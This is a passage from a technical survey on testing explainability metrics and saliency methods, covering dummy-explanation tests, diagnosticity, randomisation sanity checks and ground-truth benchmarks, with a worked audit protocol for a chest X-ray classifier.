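*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the MetaQuantus framework to a new field, testing metrics for explanations of remote-sensing image classifiers. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) argues that MetaQuantus led to no clear conclusions about robustness metrics, and instead tests two such metrics in scenarios where the true robustness is known.

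### Replacing the explanation with a dummy

A more direct test is to give the metric a dummy explanation, one made without looking at the model. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) used 14 metrics to compare three dummies with nine real explanation methods. The dummies were a map with a random value for every pixel, an edge detector, and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. The tests used a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and another ResNet-50 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

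Where a dummy explanation should rank depends on what the metric measures. A fixed blob, for example, never changes, so it is perfectly robust and a sound robustness metric should rank it first.

| Family | Expected result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity (3 metrics) | The blob does badly because it covers a large area | As expected |
| Robustness (3 metrics) | The blob does well, and edges and random maps do badly | Two metrics behaved as expected, but the local Lipschitz estimate put edge detection among the best methods |
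| Randomisation (2 metrics) | Edges and the blob do badly because they ignore the model | As expected, but random maps did well |
| Faithfulness (6 metrics) | All three dummies do badly | No metric achieved this for every network and dataset |

The random maps did well on randomisation metrics because Stassin and colleagues drew a new map each time, even for the same image. These metrics give a better score to an explanation that changes when the model's weights or the class change, which a newly drawn random map always does. Drawing one random map per image and keeping it fixed would prevent this.

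The faithfulness results are more worrying. Pixel-flipping and selectivity, a version of it that removes patches instead of pixels, both gave random maps a good rank on a ResNet-50. One of the two monotonicity metrics, which check whether the model's score rises as more important pixels are added, ranked the central blob first on one dataset and last on the other. On VGG-16, all the methods had similar average ranks, so the metrics barely distinguished them.

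Some of these results may not reflect a flaw in the metric. Photographers tend to put the main object in the middle, so a central blob often covers pixels that the classifier really uses. The blob is a poor explanation method because it would give the same answer for any model, but its ranking of the pixels in a particular photograph may be fairly accurate, and a deletion test measures only the ranking.

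The good rank of random maps in pixel-flipping is harder to justify. Stassin and colleagues note that gradient-based methods, whose maps are scattered pixels, usually beat all others on pixel-flipping and selectivity. Random maps are scattered too, and a network that was not trained on images full of isolated black dots may lose confidence whichever pixels they cover, which would be another case of the out-of-distribution problem. Stassin and colleagues recommend using these metrics only to compare methods with similar maps.

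### Redundant metrics and the effect of the replacement value

Stassin and colleagues also looked for metrics that rank the explanation methods in the same order. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of methods that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They called two metrics potentially redundant when tau was above 0.9. With twelve methods, including the dummies, two such metrics can disagree on at most three of the 66 pairs.

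Two pairs of metrics reached this level. The tau between the complexity metric and sparseness, which measures how concentrated a heatmap is, was 0.94 to 1.0 in all three settings. Max-sensitivity and its average version reached 0.91 and 1.0 on ImageNet and 0.88 on CIFAR-10. No pair of faithfulness metrics had a statistically significant correlation in every setting.

Two metrics with redundant rankings can still differ in how well they detect a worthless explanation. In one of Hedström and colleagues' ImageNet tests, disrupted cases scored worse 65.3% of the time with sparseness but only 22.5% with the complexity metric. Before dropping one of the two, an auditor should therefore compare how their scores respond to disruption as well as how they rank explanations.

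*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to find out what a new metric adds. The metric builds a predictor from an explanation and tests how well that predictor matches the model on new data. The paper correlates the metric's rankings with those of five established metrics and concludes that the new metric is a faithfulness metric but doesn't duplicate any other.

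Stassin and colleagues also found that rankings changed with the replacement value when they compared black, white and two kinds of random values on ImageNet with the ResNet-50. Selectivity's rankings stayed similar, with a tau above 0.85 for every pair of replacement values. For the other five faithfulness metrics, tau was always below 0.9, and for pixel-flipping and one monotonicity metric it sometimes fell below 0.2. The agreement between those two metrics also varied, from a tau of −0.67 with white to −0.01 with one of the random values. A metric may therefore pass a dummy test with black pixels but fail it with white ones.

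### Diagnosticity

A rank on a dummy test shows where the dummy came on average. It does not show how often the metric gets an individual comparison right. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of this called diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = probability that the metric scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v

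Here u and v are two explanations of the same output. Nobody knows for certain which of two ordinary explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues compared real explanations with random ones:

1. Pick a text at random and explain the classifier's output with a randomly chosen method. They used LIME, word removal, gradients and integrated gradients, with two versions of each of the last two.
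2. Make a random explanation by giving each word an importance between 0 and 1.
3. Record whether the metric gives the real explanation the better score.
4. Repeat this for many texts. The share of correct choices is the estimated diagnosticity.

They also proved a limit on the error this introduces. If the random explanation in every pair has less than an ε chance of being the better one, the estimate differs from the true diagnosticity by less than ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, a perfect metric would still score above 0.9.

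Chan and colleagues tested six metrics on film reviews and news articles, with BERT and a smaller convolutional network as the classifiers. A conflict like the one between {A} and {C} in the film-review example prompted the tests. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME ranked first of four methods on one metric and last on sufficiency.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity. Two metrics that correlate the importance of words with changes in the model's output also did fairly well, but they took much longer to compute because they need about one model output per word. Comprehensiveness needs six outputs however long the text is, one for the original and one for each of five shortened versions.

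The two metrics with the worst results record only changes in the predicted class. One checks whether removing the most important word changes the class, and the other measures the share of words removed before the class changes.

Part of that poor result may come from how diagnosticity treats ties. Suppose removing the top word changes the predicted class for 20% of real explanations and, independently, for 5% of random ones. The metric then scores the real explanation higher in 19% of pairs, the random one higher in 4%, and the two equally in 77%. Diagnosticity counts only the wins, so it is 0.19, even though the real explanation scores higher in 83% of the pairs that aren't tied. Such a metric is no use for judging a single text, but it could still separate real explanations from random ones over thousands of texts. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately would show this.

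High diagnosticity is also only limited evidence that a metric works, because random importance scores are the easiest bad explanations to detect. A metric could recognise them every time and still be unable to tell a good heatmap from one that is plausible but wrong. The method assumes that real explanations are nearly always better than random ones. This is uncertain, since gradients sometimes did worse than a random ordering in DeYoung and colleagues' study, so if a metric often prefers the random explanation, the explanation method may be at fault rather than the metric. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to written explanations by editing the models.

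### A minimum protocol

The auditor can combine these tests into one and run it on her own classifier before she trusts a metric. Neither Stassin and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues set a pass mark, so the thresholds below are working conventions based on ordinary statistics.

**Choose comparators that could plausibly win.** As noted earlier, smooth heatmaps should have to beat random blobs and not just scattered pixels. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, saw the effect of smoothness when they blurred the maps of two gradient-based methods. For one of them, SmoothGrad, the ROAD score improved from 0.447 to 0.185, where lower is better. That took it from the worst of eight methods to third best. The auditor should therefore use at least these four comparators:

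| Comparator | What it could reveal if it does well |
|---|---|
| Random blobs as smooth as the real heatmaps | The score depends on the shape of the map |
| The heatmap of another patient with the same prediction | Any typical heatmap would get a good score |
| A fixed blob over the middle of the chest | The score depends on where the lungs usually are |
| Edge detection | The score depends on outlines in the image |

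Before running the test, she should write down which comparators ought to lose. For a faithfulness metric, all four should lose on average, though another patient's heatmap may come close because chest X-rays look alike.

**Number of X-rays and random maps.** With one random map per X-ray, the 95% interval for the share of wins is about 4 percentage points either way for 500 X-rays and about 7 for 200. To judge a single heatmap, she can compare it with 19 random maps of the same X-ray. A heatmap no better than random would beat all 19 only one time in 20. Keeping the same random maps when she changes the replacement value makes the two results comparable.

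**The right margin depends on the decision.** If she only wants to compare methods by their average scores, the whole 95% interval for the share of wins should lie above 50% for every comparator and for at least two replacement values. If she wants to rely on scores for individual heatmaps, a reasonable minimum is a win on 90% of X-rays, which roughly matches Tomsett and colleagues' minimum alpha.

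Testing several explanation methods can help show whether a bad score is due to one method. If Grad-CAM scores worse than random blobs but two other methods score much better than the blobs, the problem is probably Grad-CAM. If every method scores worse than the blobs, the metric may be unsuitable, or the classifier may respond too weakly to any one region. In either case, an evaluator cannot use the metric on that classifier.

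In the earlier example, Grad-CAM beat random blobs on 71% of 500 X-rays with one replacement value and on 58% with another. The intervals around both figures lie above 50%, so the metric passes this part of the test for average scores. Both rates are well below 90%, so a good score for one patient's heatmap would be weak evidence of that heatmap's quality. If edge detection beat random blobs as often as Grad-CAM did, the metric would fail for average scores as well.

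## What randomisation checks show about an explanation method

The auditor can also test her explanation method directly with a randomisation check, a kind of sanity check in which she scrambles what the classifier has learned and sees whether the heatmaps change. If a heatmap looks the same for a trained network and a scrambled one, she can't learn anything from it about what the classifier learned. A sound method should pass sanity checks, but passing them doesn't prove that a method is sound.

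### Scrambling the weights and shuffling the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two checks. The first scrambles the network's weights:

1. Compute explanations for a set of images with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer, the one closest to the output, with random numbers. Compute the explanations again and measure how similar they are to the originals.
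3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.

For the second check, the team shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of them. Such a network has only memorised its training data, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its heatmaps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the explanation method reveals nothing about how images relate to labels.

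The team measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. Two were Spearman correlations between the pixels' attributions, one using their signed values and the other their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. When the team compared pure noise with gradient maps of 50 photographs, all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so values clearly above zero indicate real similarity.

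The table shows the results of scrambling the weights. The main test scrambled Inception v3, an image network from the mid-2010s, in 17 stages.

| Method | Effect on the maps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Changed substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changed, although SSIM stayed high | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation (gradients with negative values discarded on the way back through the network) | Hardly changed | Fail |
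| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the previous two methods) | Hardly changed | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | The object stayed visible and similarity stayed high without signs, but the signed correlation fell to about zero | Mixed |

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again when the model was trained on shuffled labels. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but on images of handwritten digits they still covered most of the digit, so they would have looked reasonable to anyone who did not know the labels had been shuffled.

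### The comparison with edge detection

Edge detection uses no trained network, yet on ImageNet photographs its output looked very much like the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the methods that failed the randomisation checks. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias. For example, someone who knows the network predicted a bird may take the bird's outline as the reason for the prediction.

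The team showed how this could affect medical images, using a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation gave almost identical maps for the trained network and one with completely random weights. An auditor could not use maps like these to tell whether her classifier relied on the metal token, because they would look almost the same if the classifier had learned nothing.

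Part of the reason is how image networks are built. The team analysed a network in which one small filter slides across the image and feeds a unit at each position. Each unit is either on or off, and the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine units around it are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges can appear in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

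### When the task makes the maps look alike

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can cause a method to fail a randomisation check. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a random network may respond to it too, and a correct map could mark the digit for both networks. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, a common cause of both what the trained network learns and which images the method is tested on. It can hide the effect of swapping the trained network for a random one.

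They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label, and trained a network that reached about 77% accuracy. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. It also highlighted the object that determined the label, as ordinary gradients did.

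The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye and covers only two explanation methods. It still refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but it does not justify using the method on the bone X-rays, where the maps were almost identical. The objection also does not undermine Adebayo and colleagues' advice to reject a method that fails to respond to something that matters for the task. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

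An auditor of a pneumonia classifier could train a second network to identify the hospital from the same X-rays, as Zech and colleagues did. If her explanation method produces the same maps for both networks, the maps probably reflect the image more than the model.

### Signs, multipliers and text

A perfect explanation can also seem to fail a randomisation check because of how similarity is calculated. For example, if a model multiplies each of four pixels by a weight and adds up the results, gradient times input gives each pixel's exact contribution compared with a blank image.

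| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weights | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Attributions with trained weights | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Random weights | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Attributions with random weights | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

Both sets of attributions are correct. If their signs are dropped, the pixels rank in the same order in both, so the Spearman correlation is 1 and the method seems not to depend on the model. With signs, the correlation is −0.33. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly objected to dropping the signs in 2018 and showed that integrated gradients passes the check when the signs are kept.

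Integrated gradients multiplies its result by the difference between the image and a reference image, which can carry the object's outline into the map whatever the model's weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this step in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. Without the multiplication, the SSIM between maps made before and after scrambling the weights fell by almost half. Guided backpropagation has no such multiplication, so its failure must have another cause.

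The researchers then ran the check on a version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of short texts. The attributions from integrated gradients changed completely, with or without the multiplier. The researchers suggest that this is because the numbers representing a word have no visible structure comparable to an outline. The method also adds many positive and negative values to get one attribution per word, and these largely cancel out. They conclude that results for images do not transfer directly to text.

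The difference between images and text may be smaller than it looks, because the main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Spearman correlations were close to zero for both. The averages also covered only ten examples. The study is a good reason to rerun the check on new kinds of data, but weak evidence that text is inherently different.

Reviewers have read the same mixed result in opposite ways. Kokhlikyan and colleagues say integrated gradients fails the original check on images, while Sarpong and Commey list it as passing in a table.

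### What survives when scrambling starts at the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation check disagreed with a deletion test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradients on the check, but clearly better on the deletion test, in which the team replaced the highest-ranked patches with blurred copies. Five of the paper's six authors had helped devise layer-wise relevance propagation. The team acknowledges that deletion tests also have flaws, so the disagreement doesn't show which test is wrong.

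Their main argument is that a faithful map should change only partly when the scrambling starts at the top. They give three reasons:

- **The lower layers limit what the upper layers can use.** If the trained lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map would leave the lake dark in both cases.
- **Strong signals tend to stay strong.** Suppose two equally large groups of signals enter a unit with random weights, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. By the team's formula, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.
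- **Some networks carry signals around a layer.** These routes are called skip connections. When the team scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) scrambled networks from the bottom layer up as well as from the top down, to test whether the order matters. In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance once they had scrambled a single layer. But the maps changed more when they started at the bottom, including those from guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of the network's processing has survived.

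*GeoXplain* (2026), a study of a weather model, shows the same limit on partial scrambling. The maps became less similar to the originals as the scrambling moved down from the output, but they collapsed completely only when it reached the input layers.

These arguments apply only to partly scrambled networks, so they can't explain the bone X-ray result. There, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a network with entirely random weights as for the trained one. The auditor can avoid most of the problem by comparing the trained network's maps with those from a fully scrambled network.

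### Why noisy maps pass

Binder and colleagues also proved that the similarity measure rewards noise. For a patch in maps A and B, a standard form of SSIM is:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average attribution in the patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second factor is close to zero. A method that returned fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Correlations have the same weakness. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their success on the check.

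*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper on a new attribution method, reports a similarity of 0.051 after scrambling and concludes that the attributions depend on the model. But noise would also score close to zero. To rule this out, the auditor could leave the classifier intact, change the X-ray imperceptibly, and see how much the map changes. If it changes as much as it does after scrambling, the low similarity is weak evidence that the attributions depend on the model.

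Smooth maps have the opposite problem. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full scrambling, but the top 10% of regions before and after overlapped by only 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance. The method therefore appears to clearly fail the check when measured by cosine similarity but clearly pass it when measured by overlap. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a method had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 after its network's last three layers were scrambled, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56.

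Researchers have responded in different ways. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the problems that Binder and colleagues found. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares maps from a trained model with maps from five random ones, and compares both sets with the input. If both sets closely match the input, their similarity to each other probably comes from the input.

### Two proposed repairs

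Hedström and colleagues proposed two new versions of the weight check, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT).

Smooth MPRT (sMPRT) reduces the noise before comparing the maps. For both the trained and scrambled networks, it makes 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and averages their explanations, then compares the two averages. On ImageNet, gradient-based methods did worse than in the original check, as expected if noise had helped them. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise of this kind explains only a small part of the gap.

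Efficient MPRT (eMPRT) measures whether the map becomes more complex after full scrambling:

eMPRT = (complexity after scrambling − complexity before) / complexity before

eMPRT measures complexity by sorting the attributions into 100 ranges of values and calculating their entropy, which is higher when the pixels are spread more evenly. Suppose 90% of the pixels in the original map fall in one range and 10% in another, so the entropy is 0.325. If scrambling the model spreads them evenly over four ranges, the entropy rises to 1.386, and eMPRT, the relative increase, is 3.26. A higher eMPRT is better, whereas the other versions of the test reward low similarity between the two maps.

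eMPRT should give fresh noise a score close to zero, because noise is about equally complex before and after scrambling. The noise did score lower than under the original check, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation sometimes ranked below it by small margins. eMPRT also does not measure where the attributions are. If scrambling moved a bright patch from the lung to the corner without altering the values, the score would be zero even though the explanation had changed.

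The new versions need very different amounts of computation. For a network scrambled in 17 stages, the original check needs 18 explanations per image, sMPRT needs 900 and eMPRT needs two. *REPEAT* (2024), which estimates how uncertain explanations are, adopted eMPRT because the original takes a lot of computation.

The team compared the three versions using the MetaQuantus framework, which gives 0.5 to a metric whose scores never change. They ran 16 tests, one for each combination of four network-dataset pairs and four sets of explanation methods.

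| Version | Average on small images | Average on ImageNet | Tests in which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MPRT | 0.600 | 0.623 | 0 |
| sMPRT | 0.614 | 0.635 | 7 |
| eMPRT | 0.668 | 0.625 | 9 |

One of the repairs always did best, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. eMPRT's advantage almost disappeared on ImageNet, which is closer to most practical uses. The results also depend on MetaQuantus's doubtful assumption that disruption makes explanations worse.

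Later evidence is mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, which used satellite and aerial images, found randomisation metrics more stable than faithfulness metrics, but stability alone doesn't make them valid. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) found that Grad-CAM scored zero or close to it on all three versions of the randomisation metric, and concluded that these metrics were unsuitable for Grad-CAM. However, it counted a lower eMPRT score as better, while the original definition counts a higher score as better. Under the original definition, Grad-CAM did well on the two similarity tests and badly on eMPRT.

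### How much a result should change trust in a method

A check should change the auditor's trust only as far as faithful and unfaithful methods get different results. Bayes' rule gives the exact amount:

chance of being faithful after a pass = (chance of being faithful beforehand × chance that a faithful method passes) / overall chance of a pass

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her method is faithful, treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question for simplicity. She believes that 95% of faithful methods and 60% of unfaithful ones pass the check. This is like choosing a method at random from 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful ones. The last two rows show what happens if confounders, such as the choice of task or similarity measure, make 30% of the faithful methods fail.

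| Result | Faithful methods | Unfaithful methods | Chance that the method is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95 | 60 | 95/155 = 61% |
| Fail | 5 | 40 | 5/45 = 11% |
| Pass, with confounders | 70 | 60 | 70/130 = 54% |
| Fail, with confounders | 30 | 40 | 30/70 = 43% |

In the first case, a pass raises her trust only a little, because many unfaithful methods also pass, while a failure is strong evidence against the method. With confounders, she learns little from either result. If faithful and unfaithful methods both passed 70% of the time, her estimate would stay at 50% whatever the result.

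The updated estimate also depends on the starting one. If she had started at 80% based on other evidence, a pass without confounders would raise the chance to 86% and a failure would lower it to 33%. Repeating the check with new random weights shows whether the result was specific to one set of weights. But the repeats share the same task and similarity measure, so she should not count five passes as five independent pieces of evidence.

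### What a pass or a failure justifies

If noise can be ruled out, a pass shows that the explanations depend on the model's weights, but not that they represent the model correctly. Suppose a method reverses the pixel ranking in every faithful map, putting the most important pixel last. The check can't distinguish its maps from the faithful ones, because reversing the rankings from both before and after the weights are scrambled leaves the correlation between them the same.

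Failing a randomisation check is good evidence against using an explanation method on the model and type of data tested, provided the auditor has dealt with the known confounders. This means scrambling all the weights, keeping the signs in the maps where they are meaningful, and using several random networks and more than one similarity measure. If the maps still barely change, they cannot help her find out what the classifier learned. The method may not fail on text or on a different imaging task.

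Scores from a randomisation check are not a sound basis for ranking explanation methods. A method with a similarity of 0.05 after scrambling is not necessarily more faithful than one with 0.20, because its maps may be noisier. If scrambling left part of the network intact, the higher similarity may even be the more accurate result. The rankings also depend on the version of the check. Guided backpropagation failed the original version but ranked above several gradient-based methods on eMPRT.

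Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether scrambling affects the explanation at all. Even that decision requires a cut-off. Hedström and colleagues concluded that every method they tested passed, including guided backpropagation, because all the explanations changed to some degree. The auditor should set the cut-off in advance, for example by requiring scrambling to change the map much more than an imperceptible change to the X-ray does. If Grad-CAM and integrated gradients both pass, she needs a different test to choose between them.

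## Building benchmarks with known answers

If Grad-CAM and integrated gradients both pass a randomisation check, the auditor can score and compare them on a benchmark for which she already knows the correct explanations. Researchers build such benchmarks by designing the model, the data or both. She can also use the benchmark to test a faithfulness metric, because a sound one should give higher scores to explanations that match the correct ones.

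### Where the ground truth comes from

| Source | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a known formula | The formula gives each feature a definite share | Features that act together have no single correct split, and large networks may behave differently |
| A computer-drawn scene with the relevant object marked | The network relies on that object | It may use shadows, outlines or other objects |
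| An object pasted onto a scene | A network that names the scene needs the object less than the pixels it covers | The answer is only a comparison, not an amount |
| A drawn object with removable parts | Removing a part shows how much it matters | The incomplete object may look unfamiliar to the network |
| A shortcut planted in the training data | The trained model uses the shortcut | The model may ignore it, or the result may hold only for obvious shortcuts |

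The correct attributions for the model 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c can be worked out by hand from its formula. This is harder for a trained network, which may not have learned the formula that generated its data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for tables, generated rows of 20 features in which only five determined the class, and derived the correct attributions from the formula. It then explained a neural network trained on those rows. The benchmark scores only the rows that the network classified correctly, about 921 of 1,000 in the simplest dataset, but the network could classify a row correctly without weighing the five features as the formula does.

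*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that ground truth from synthetic data is trustworthy only if the model is handcrafted too, because many models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features (the Rashomon effect).

Pasting objects into images at least lets researchers check the trained network's behaviour. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) trained a network to name the scene in images that also contained a pasted object. When the team removed the object, the network's confidence rose in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly and stayed roughly the same in the rest. A sound method should therefore give the object less attribution than the scene pixels it covers. The object can still affect the network's output, though, and if it lowers the network's confidence, a signed attribution could correctly give it a negative value.

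*FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 drawings of 50 invented bird species. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, so removing one part never turns it into another valid species. A researcher can compare a network's scores for a bird with and without its beak. The difference measures how important the beak is to the network, so nobody has to label that importance by hand. The result still depends on whether the researcher removes parts one at a time or together.

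### Questions about drawn scenes

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used a network that answers questions about computer-drawn scenes. Each of their 10,000 images shows three to ten objects on a grey surface. Each simple question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, concerns a single object, and the drawing software provides that object's exact outline. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly.

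The team scored heatmaps in two ways:

mass accuracy = attribution inside the outline / attribution in the whole image

rank accuracy = share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the outline

Here K is the number of pixels inside the outline. The table shows averages for correctly answered questions. "Large targets" are objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects | Rank accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, large targets |
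|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradients | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

These results almost reverse those of Adebayo and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation failed the randomisation checks and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a model takes the test too far from the prediction people want explained. The table gives this some support. Of the attribution that guided backpropagation put on objects, about 80% (0.58 of 0.72) fell on the one object the question was about, whereas an edge detector would have outlined every object regardless of the question.

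The score of 0.09 overstates the case against Grad-CAM, whose maps are enlarged from a coarse grid and so spill over the edges of small objects. On large objects, its rank accuracy equals that of gradients. Samek helped devise layer-wise relevance propagation, the winning method, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

For complex questions, which may involve counting or comparing objects, the team found no single way to define the relevant objects, so it made several masks. The choice of mask affected how the explanation methods ranked. With the strictest mask, excitation backpropagation, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, had a higher mass accuracy than integrated gradients (0.78 against 0.67). With a mask containing every object that any step of the question picks out, integrated gradients scored slightly higher (0.87 against 0.86).

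### A planted shortcut from start to finish

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in text and checked that the model had learned them. One of their shortcuts uses the order of two invented words, here called P and Q. For film reviews, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Add P and Q to the model's vocabulary. Neither occurs in the original reviews.
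2. Pick a review at random, insert both words at random positions, and set the label by their order. If P comes first, the review counts as negative, and if Q comes first, as positive, whatever the review says.
3. Add enough of these altered reviews to make the dataset 20% larger.
4. Insert P or Q alone into some of the original reviews without changing the label. Neither word then predicts the label by itself, and the model gets used to seeing both.
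5. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
6. Test both models on reviews that all contain the shortcut.
7. If the first model has learned the shortcut, explain its outputs and see whether P and Q rank at the top.

Step 6 proves that the models use the shortcut. Across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, every model trained on mixed data was right at least 99.7% of the time, while the models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict the new labels. Results were very similar on test sets where the shortcut always contradicted the original label. On ordinary reviews, the models with the shortcut were on average at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the others, so a standard accuracy test would hardly have revealed the shortcut.

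Two scores then measure how well a method finds the shortcut. Precision is the share of the top two words that are P or Q. Rank is how far down the list a reader must go to find both. If a method puts P first and Q fifth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 5.

The table compares precision on short film reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Gradient methods produce a list of values for each word, then combine them into one attribution.

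| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, combined as the length of the list | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradients, combined as the average of the list | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM. Even a small change, averaging the gradient values instead of taking their length, cut precision on BERT by more than half. A method that found an easy shortcut could also do poorly on a harder one. On long film reviews, gradient times input found a single planted word every time for the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the word mattered only if another word was also present. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

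Some shortcuts are only partly learned. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trains a separate classifier at each level. As the share of images with the block rises, the classifiers do worse on clean images, so attributions to the real contents of the image should shrink too. But accuracy on clean images is an imperfect measure of how much a classifier relies on the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues' text models followed the shortcut whenever it was present and still did well without it.

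### Labels and the trained model

The main objection to these benchmarks is that the ground truth records which features the designer made relevant, but the trained model may use others. Suppose a designer sets the label equal to feature A, but feature B always has the same value as A in the data. A model that reads only B makes perfect predictions. If the ground truth marks A as the relevant feature, a faithful explanation of this model scores zero, while an explanation that wrongly identifies A gets a perfect score.

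Vandersmissen and Oramas raise this objection to masks drawn by people, which reflect human ideas of relevance. Artificial data gives the designer more control but doesn't establish what the model learned.

One reply is to remove alternative clues from the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Because these backgrounds carry no information about the shape, the paper concludes that any attribution to them is an error. This is reasonable for distant parts of the picture but less certain at the edge of a shape, where the network may need pixels on both sides to detect the outline. Arras and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their benchmark, where the network could use an object's shadow to recognise its shape.

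Arras and colleagues also looked for questions on which the label was very unlikely to be wrong. A network can read an object's colour only from the object itself, so a correct answer must depend on those pixels. The three best heatmap methods scored about the same on colour questions as on simple questions in general, with differences of at most 0.02 in mass accuracy. They take this as evidence that the network focuses on the target for every type of question. This reasoning is partly circular, because it uses heatmaps to justify the labels that will be used to evaluate heatmaps. The colour argument also shows only that the target matters. Other objects may matter too, because the network may have to compare several to find the right one.

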